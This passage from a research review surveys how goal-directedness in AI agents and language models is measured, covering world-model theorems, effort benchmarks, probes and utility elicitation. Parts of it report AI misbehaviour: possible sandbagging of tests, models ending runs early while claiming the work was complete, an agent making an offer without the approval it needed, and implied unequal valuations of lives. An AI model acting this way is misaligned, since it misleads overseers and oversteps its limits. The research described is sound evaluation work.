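Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They used a simpler method than the one in the proof, in which the agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. On the ice, a mouse would bet on two slips in a row (6.3 per cent likely) over ten successes in a row (5.6 per cent), but on the ten successes over three slips in a row (1.6 per cent). The method estimates p at 0.72 from that switch.

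The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition and its guarantee did not apply. The method still worked as long as an agent did fairly well on average, which is encouraging for other systems that don't meet the condition. Beyond depth 50 the error hardly fell, probably because the remaining error came from gaps in what the agents had learned.

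These agents planned with explicit world models, although the method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. Only the proof supports the claim that every competent agent must have one.

That claim is also weaker than the title suggests, because an agent "contains" a world model here if someone could compute one from its policy. Richens and colleagues say the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, even though a table does no search and so has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

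The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that randomizes its choices must still learn about its environment, though the estimates are worse and the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The new proof also applies to less general agents. It uses goals that offer only two sequences of outcomes, whereas the bets in the original proof allow for every possible sequence, which means 1,024 for ten attempts. The error still shrinks, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

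### New environments require causal knowledge

Knowing what one's actions do in a single environment isn't enough to cope with a different one. Suppose a mouse can reach some cheese when a hatch opens, and a bell rings whenever it does. To pursue many goals in this grid, the mouse needs to know which moves lead to the bell ringing and the hatch opening, but not whether the bell opens the hatch or the hatch rings the bell. If the experimenter silences the bell, however, the mouse needs to know which causes which, because it can no longer reach the cheese if the bell was what opened the hatch.

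*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and that an optimal agent must have learned the true one. An experimenter can recover this model by making the changes and recording how the agent's policy responds. Someone who has watched the mouse only while the bell worked can't tell what it will do when the bell is silent.

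### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such an observer can still predict. Their assumptions favour the observer, who sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it gets. The agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original environment are correct, a condition Bellot and colleagues call grounding. The observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's causal model.

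In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients belong to five equally common types, which the system can't observe. Each type has a blood pressure reading of 0 or 1.

| Type of patient | Reading | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

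Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system learns to prescribe treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets everybody's reading to 1.

Types 1 and 4 had that reading already. Treatment 1 works for both of them and treatment 0 only for type 4. Nobody has seen what happens to the other three types when their reading is 1, so the system could believe anything about them. It may expect treatment 1 to work for between 40 and 100 per cent of the new patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. Bellot and colleagues give one causal model in which treatment 1 works for 80 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, and another in which treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. Both models fit all the data but lead to opposite prescriptions.

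The expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 without observations, but it still includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

More generally, write Y = 1 for a healthy patient and Z for the variable that the change fixes at the value z. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

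P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)

The left side is d's worst possible result in the new environment, and the right side is d*'s best. If no decision satisfies this, two causal models fit the data but disagree about whether d* is best. Prediction becomes possible when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had a reading of 1, and the share of all patients who had that reading and recovered was 80 per cent with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.8 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the system would certainly prescribe treatment 1.

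Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table gives a lower limit on the advantage that the system might assign to each treatment over the other. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the lower limit for the other is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | Lower limit for treatment 1 | Lower limit for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about the original patients; everyone's reading is now 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
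| The same, but the beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Correct beliefs, but the system pursues a proxy that agrees with health in at least 90% of healthy cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Correct beliefs; the share with a reading of 1 rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, both limits fall to −1 and behaviour is no guide. The same happens if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range.

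Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. For example, the system may or may not believe that a decision would have served a person equally well had they belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with it holding this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that it intends to be unfair in this sense.

These limits are worst cases over every causal model that fits, including some that no sensible system would learn. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing even part of the causal structure gives tighter limits, and a preference for simple models would presumably help too. But the medical example requires only a hidden difference between patients, which is common in real hospitals.

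### What an outside observer can change

Someone who can use a deployed AI system but not retrain it can still change its goal. Richens and colleagues' method needs only the system's choices, so it works even if the weights are private, but it takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 attempts in each bet, an observer who halves the range of k with each question needs about seven questions per transition, or about 14,000 altogether. Most real environments have far more than 20 states. The observer also controls only the goal in the instructions, and the system may have others.

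An observer can also build a test environment and alter it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 language model, in grids that they rotated and mirrored. They also swapped the start and goal squares and added keys that opened nothing. These changes put the model in new situations without changing what its moves do. Swapping the controls would also change what its moves do, and the observer could either announce the swap in the prompt or let the model discover it.

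To test a policy that no longer learns, Kenton and colleagues would need to repeat the system's training with different consequences, which most outsiders cannot do. Those outsiders can test only whether the system adapts within a single run. They also can't see the system's utility, which Bellot and colleagues take as given in their basic results. Amin and Singh avoid that problem by having the experimenter choose the environments, but Arghal and colleagues think the method's assumptions, such as perfect optimisation in every new environment, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

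Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with goals of its own might behave well in a test, or deliberately fail it, if that served those goals. To guard against this, the observer would have to make changes that look like ordinary use, unlike swapping the controls in a grid.

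## Testing language models on goals they are given

A tester can write the objective into a language model's prompt and so doesn't have to guess which objective to look for. Objectives that don't appear in the prompt are harder to test for. Even when the objective is given, it can be hard to tell why a model fails to achieve it, because the model may lack the necessary ability or may have it and not use it.

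### Performance compared with ability

MEG gives these two mice the same score if they reach the cheese equally often. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues designed the measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to tell them apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

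Here R is the total reward, π is the model's actual policy, π₀ picks actions at random, and π* is the best policy the model's capabilities allow.

Suppose two mice each reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time, while a random mouse would reach it 50 per cent of the time. An experimenter tests their sense of smell separately and finds that the first mouse can smell where the cheese is 80 per cent of the time, and the second every time. The first scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because it does all it can. The second scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For a stone that can only stay put, the actual, random and best possible policies are the same, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined, and that seems right for something with only one option.

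### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues put models in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can stack the blocks and measure them. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent of the block's height, and the researchers tell the model in the prompt that repeated measurements help. For example, a model that measured a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each would put them in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time, but this would fall to about 1 per cent if it measured each block ten times.

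There were four tasks (in the everyday sense of jobs to do).

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
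| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, with a 20 per cent chance at each step that a random action replaces the chosen one | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested what a model could do by giving it each part of the job separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then drew errors at random from these, added them to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 draws shows how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job.

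Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm high. Towers built from two random blocks average 16.33 cm. If the simulated towers average 16.9 cm and the model's real towers average 16.6 cm, the model's score is 0.27 / 0.57, or about 0.47.

The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Everitt and colleagues queried them in March and April 2025, so all are now more than a year and a half old. They also tried models in "thinking" mode, but those models often made up the environment's replies.

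Most models did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, falling short on information gathering and the combined task by margins small enough to be due to chance. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a further task than when finding the heights was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

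A model could score well without performing well. No model was perfect at planning and executing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on it because they built towers as well within the full task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task.

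The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except among the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a persistence test, where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This consistency suggests the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks.

### What a shortfall means

The score measures effort only if the separate tests show what a model can do. A model that measures carelessly in every task would seem less able than it is, and could then score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible, but relying on it makes it easy to miss a model that puts little effort into any task.

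The opposite mistake is to treat an inability to combine the parts as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach. They also led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves, with Gemini 1.5 Flash a partial exception, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem. But organising one's own work is arguably an ability too, and this comparison doesn't separate that ability from effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is more direct evidence of a lack of effort, since that model evidently knew what to do next.

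Training may also have given models other objectives, such as finishing promptly or keeping answers short. A model that measures each block once may be giving up some accuracy for brevity. In that case, the score measures how much weight the model gives the stated goal relative to its other objectives.

Changing the prompt had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it did not perform as well as its abilities allowed.

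Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten such additions on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old by then. Describing a task as meaningless or futile reduced effort and the quality of the work in all five. Threats, encouragement and promises of money had mixed effects. However, a prompt that says there is no point in trying hard is a kind of instruction, so a model that then does less may be following its prompt.

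### Newer models that stop early

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs in which seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on research-engineering problems with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 per cent of the runs, the model ended the run itself, typically with about two thirds of the time left.

To estimate how many points a run lost by stopping early, they compared it with other runs of the same model on the same problem that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. They serve as the estimate of what the model could do, as the separate ability tests did with the blocks. The comparison isn't perfect, because a run that continues may have had a promising idea left to try. But restarting the model whenever it quit also added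 4.4 points within the same time limit.

A model that stops early may still be pursuing the highest possible score and have wrongly judged that it has finished. Of the runs that the model ended, 87 per cent closed with a claim that the work was complete, and the model checked the clock in only 10 per cent of all runs.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, on jobs made longer by linking simulated business activities. The share of goals completed fell from 90.4 per cent on the shortest jobs to 46.8 per cent on the longest. Among runs in which a model submitted a final answer that failed, the share with less than a quarter of the goals completed and over half the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4 to 54.0 per cent. The limit on tool calls did not force these runs to end, but the models might have failed even if they had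 continued, because longer jobs also have more connections between their parts.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a simulated working day in an organisation, with other models as colleagues. In three attempts at each of 100 tasks, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, one of the strongest current models, passed 84 per cent at least once but only 50 per cent every time. On about a third of the tasks, it passed in one attempt and failed in another. In one of these tasks, it played a television programming director who needed the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It followed this rule in one attempt and made the offer without approval in the other two.

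More effort would not obviously fix this. When Barres and colleagues gave models more time to reason, failures to do something necessary fell by 30 per cent, but failures to hold back from something forbidden fell by only 10 per cent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a way to model such cases, in which a system is most likely to succeed when a propensity is neither too weak nor too strong. Everitt and colleagues' score counts restraint only if the reward depends on it, and a prompt rarely lists everything that a model shouldn't do to reach its goal.

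### A grid with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a task much like the mouse's. The model, which is small by current standards and more than a year old, had to reach a goal on a square grid in as few steps as possible, moving one step at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six densities of walls, from an open floor to a maze. For each combination of size and density, they ran the model ten times on each of ten grids, for 3,000 runs in all.

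The tests used only grids that the model could see in full. When fog hid part of a grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model about a year ago, kept returning to known dead ends, so failures on such grids would have been hard to attribute to a lack of goal-directedness.

On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The figure fell from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal and the walls rather than to incidental features of the layout. But an average can conceal a bias towards one direction. If the goal is on the left as often as on the right, a model that always goes left does equally well before and after the grids are mirrored.

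In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards the key.

The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3 per cent of the moves were non-optimal and some of those would head for the key by chance. On an open floor, up to two of the four directions lead closer to any given square.

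A third design had two equally short routes to the goal, with a key on one of them, so taking the route with the key added no steps. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It succeeded slightly less often than on matching grids without a key, 71.4 per cent against 75.5, but with about a hundred runs of each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A liking for keys or a mistaken belief

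Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may compete with associations from training, because keys in games usually help the player progress. If so, the model might value keys for their own sake, as a mouse might come to like pressing a lever that used to release cheese. Or it might value only the goal and wrongly expect to need the key.

A model that read one of these grids carelessly could easily assume, mistakenly, that it had a door. The prompt explains how keys and doors work, stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, and includes an example grid with both.

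Even a small chance of needing the key could justify a detour. Suppose the model assigns a 10 per cent probability to needing the key and estimates that coming back for it would take 20 steps. Fetching it now saves two steps on average, so a one-step detour is worthwhile.

The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, but a small change to it might. If the prompt stated that the grid had no door, the model should stop fetching keys if it did so only because it expected a door, but continue if keys were a goal in themselves. Lengthening the detour would test how strong that goal was, and replacing the word "key" with a meaningless name would test whether the association with games mattered. In the original experiment, the model left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs, so if keys are a goal, it is a much weaker one than taking a short route.

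The same doubt arises when the goal changes. In one experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers rewrote a model's system prompt partway through a simulation, replacing the goal of maximising profit with an environmental one. They sent no new message announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025, consistently failed to switch. They may have overlooked the new goal, or noticed it but disregarded it because of their earlier actions.

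### Maps and plans inside the network

Evidence about a model's beliefs could help researchers decide between such explanations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations from just before and just after it reasoned about a move.

Before the model began reasoning, a probe correctly identified what a given square contained (a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal) about 70 per cent of the time. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on the 11 × 11 grids. The first probe's estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls less accurately.

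After reasoning, the decoder's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent. Another decoder identified the model's next move more often after reasoning (66.5 per cent of the time) than before (41.5 per cent), compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For plans of five moves or more, decoding worked better from the activations before reasoning, but it still got the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing.

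Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the maps that the probe recovered. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That may be true, but the maps are not a reliable record of what the model believed. Across the grid sizes, 87 per cent of its moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the recovered maps. If the model acted on its beliefs and the maps captured them, its moves should have been optimal on the maps at least as often as on the real grid. The maps did match its moves better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

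It is also unclear whether the model used the information the probes found. Replacing the activations in a single layer with those from a different grid did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, although replacing them in every layer always changed it.

A probe that finds the goal square shows that the model represents the square's position, but not that the model is trying to get there, because a model trying to avoid the square would also need to represent its position.

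### Training a classifier to detect goals

Xu and Rivera's earlier paper, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for goal-directedness itself in a network's activations. It considers two ways to generate a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The paper counts a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from the second method. If both methods were equally likely to begin with and a classifier gives the second a probability of p, the score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

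In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever settled permanently in one state, which random policies did more often. Xu and Rivera also compared ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are given in only a few states, because earning a sparse reward should require looking further ahead. Tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive.

For language models, the researchers needed a substitute for sparse rewards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on maths problems. One version learned from its errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), while others learned from their errors on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier learned to tell these versions apart from their activations. It still ranked them correctly by sparsity when the models were fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems.

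This result probably has little to do with goals. Sparse and ordinary rewards favour different policies in the small environments, but over many texts, training on randomly chosen tokens rewards the same predictions as training on all of them, with less feedback on each text. The classifier may have detected that difference in feedback. Xu and Rivera worried about a similar problem in their game experiments, where a classifier might detect how much training a policy had received.

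Rajcic and Søgaard object to reading goals from internal states at all, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings. A classifier trained on some systems may therefore fail on others. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks. Classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance.

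This test is harder than those it is meant to discredit. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights (the network's fixed settings) but not what the network does, so a classifier that reads weights has to learn to ignore many differences that don't affect behaviour. Arghal and colleagues instead used a single model's activations, which are its responses to particular inputs, and recovered the position of the goal. The objection has more force against using a probe on another model, which would probably require retraining it on examples with known answers.

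Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. Suppose a mouse has learned to look for yellow things in a grid where only cheese is yellow. A probe might find "yellow" in its brain but not "cheese", just as it might find "red" but not "door" in the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

### Acting against a belief

Between believing something and acting on it there is another step that can fail. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this in GPT-OSS-20B, using a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Write q for the model's beliefs about its current state and V(s, a) for how much it values the state that action a would lead to from state s. The gap for the action it takes is then

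gap = max_a′ E_q[V(s, a′)] − E_q[V(s, a)]

Suppose a mouse is 90 per cent sure that the cheese is on the left, and values cheese at 1 and no cheese at 0. Going left has an expected value of 0.9, and going right 0.1. The gap is therefore 0.8 if the mouse goes right and zero if it goes left, even if the cheese turns out to be on the right. Knowing where the cheese was would be worth another 0.1, because the mouse could then always get it.

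Probes supplied the beliefs, and inverse reinforcement learning supplied the values. The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model made moves that were more consistent with its apparent beliefs and values, although the probes recovered its position less precisely. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning helps the model use information it already has, without giving it a more precise representation of the grid.

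The values are a weak point in this argument. In states not used to fit them, they predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Much of the early gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the values. The method is also somewhat circular, because it infers the values from the model's choices and then uses them to judge those choices.

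Asking the model directly about the grid avoids relying on the estimated values. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still moved that way. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. Its preference changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. The model therefore usually changed its preference for some reason other than correcting a fact about the grid.

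Changing the text of the reasoning affected the model's choice of move much more than editing its activations directly, which had little effect. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the text with reasoning from a different position, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the new text, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen. Adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct nearly always changed its choice, unless its first choice already had a probability close to 1.

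*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a related failure in small models that use tools to search for information. The models often judged correctly that a source was not useful, but rarely stopped using it for that reason. When the researchers told them how many steps they had and then doubled the number, the models made about twice as many calls to the failing source and answered no more questions correctly. A test that counted only persistence, like the one with the collapsing tower, would have rated them as more goal-directed because of the extra calls.

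## Inferring goals that were not stated in the prompt

GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went out of its way to fetch a key, even though its prompt contained no instruction to collect keys. To explain such behaviour, an observer has to infer an objective that they did not supply. Researchers have tried this by making models choose between outcomes, by inferring a reward function from a model's text, and by searching models for objectives that other people had planted in them.

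### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All 23 are now about two years old or older.

Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the method assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve. Write μ(o) for the average utility of outcome o and σ²(o) for its variance. Then

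P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If cheese has an average utility of 1 and a crust 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the cheese 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so it asks mainly about outcomes that have had few comparisons and whose estimated utilities are close.

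Some utility function fits any behaviour, but the fit tested here can fail because it requires each outcome to have the same utility whichever outcome it is compared with. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of triples, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse. The largest models had cyclic preferences in less than 1 per cent of triples. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

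Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake, N, and fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b for each country. By this calculation, GPT-4o's choices imply that one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, although its answers to direct questions may deny any such preference.

The experimenter chooses which outcomes the model compares. The model can only answer A or B, and neither answer brings about the outcome it stands for. A mouse in a comparable experiment would press a lever under one of two photographs of food and get no food. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe what they measure as mainly stated preferences.

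### How much the answers depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

The order of the options mattered when a model had no strong preference. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that said "A" both times counted as indifferent. They argue that models express indifference this way, because the averaged answers fit a utility function much better. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if the habit were a meaningless bias towards one letter.

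*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested what happens when a model can say it has no preference. GPT-4o compared the lives of people from 11 countries in pairs, either on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side or on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

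The forced ranking may therefore only show how GPT-4o breaks ties. A mouse that likes cheese and nuts equally might always take the cheese if it has to choose. But such a mouse should take two nuts over one piece of cheese, so a tie-break cannot explain an exchange rate of ten to one. *Randomness, Not Representation* averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so it does not refute that result. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer to questions like these whenever one is available.

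In the same paper, reversing the order of a survey question's answer options, or asking for the answer's text instead of its number, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. These shifts don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' checks, which changed the wording but always forced a choice between two outcomes.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. A mouse that takes one crumb over a seed should also take two crumbs over the seed. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, forming seven-step ladders. They then had models choose between each step and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a given ladder and statement if the share of choices in the ladder's favour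 never fell from one step to the next stronger one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over 16 models and settings was 59.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were recent models when the paper appeared in June 2026. The larger GPT-5.4 models were not consistently more coherent than the smaller ones. Reasoning raised the figure for all four models in the table, but lowered it for another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the stronger one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could therefore order the steps correctly, but their choices didn't keep to that order when each step appeared beside something else.

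This test is strict, because a model fails if it loses one extra comparison out of 20 at any step. But a model that rejected every version of an outcome would pass, since its share would stay at zero. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the changes. A ladder's steps still helped to predict choices that Ajavi and colleagues had held back, which suggests that the models have at least rough preferences.

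### Preferring an outcome and working for it

A preference matters more if it affects what a model does outside a questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models compared the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

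| Prompt tested | Prompt compared with it | Share of wins for the prompt tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | Sponsor funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models' rankings were consistent but had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. The models were not already doing their best, because they wrote better when the prompt urged them to. They also took some account of the sponsor, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

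The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a real consequence might have changed their effort. Still, the fitted utilities predict answers to the questionnaire but not effort, so by Dennett's standard they are weak evidence of objectives that the models pursue.

### From text to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning can use ordinary text as evidence instead of questionnaire answers. To test whether this works, researchers train a model with a known reward function, then try to recover that function from what the model writes.

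Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two Pythia models from 2023, tiny by current standards, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then looked for a reward function of the form

R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b

where h(o) is the model's internal representation of a text o, and w and b are numbers to be found. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic text from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model. They adjusted w to make the first score higher than the second, with double the penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round.

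The recovered functions classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Both did slightly better than the classifier that supplied the original reward. The recovered rewards therefore differ from the original, because an exact copy would have made the same mistakes. The method also depended on knowing what to look for, since Joselowitz and colleagues sorted the texts by toxicity before they compared them. It returns a single function and does not show how many others would fit about as well.

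*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem by estimating a probability distribution over reward functions. The method assumes that a text from the trained model beats one from the original model with a probability that depends on the difference in their rewards, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options. It starts with a broad distribution over w and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs of texts. If the distribution is still broad afterwards, many reward functions remain plausible.

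The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed in every round. In a separate test on helpfulness, the recovered reward gave the trained model's text the higher score in about 73 per cent of pairs. The estimates were less certain for texts unlike those in the data, so an auditor can see where not to rely on them.

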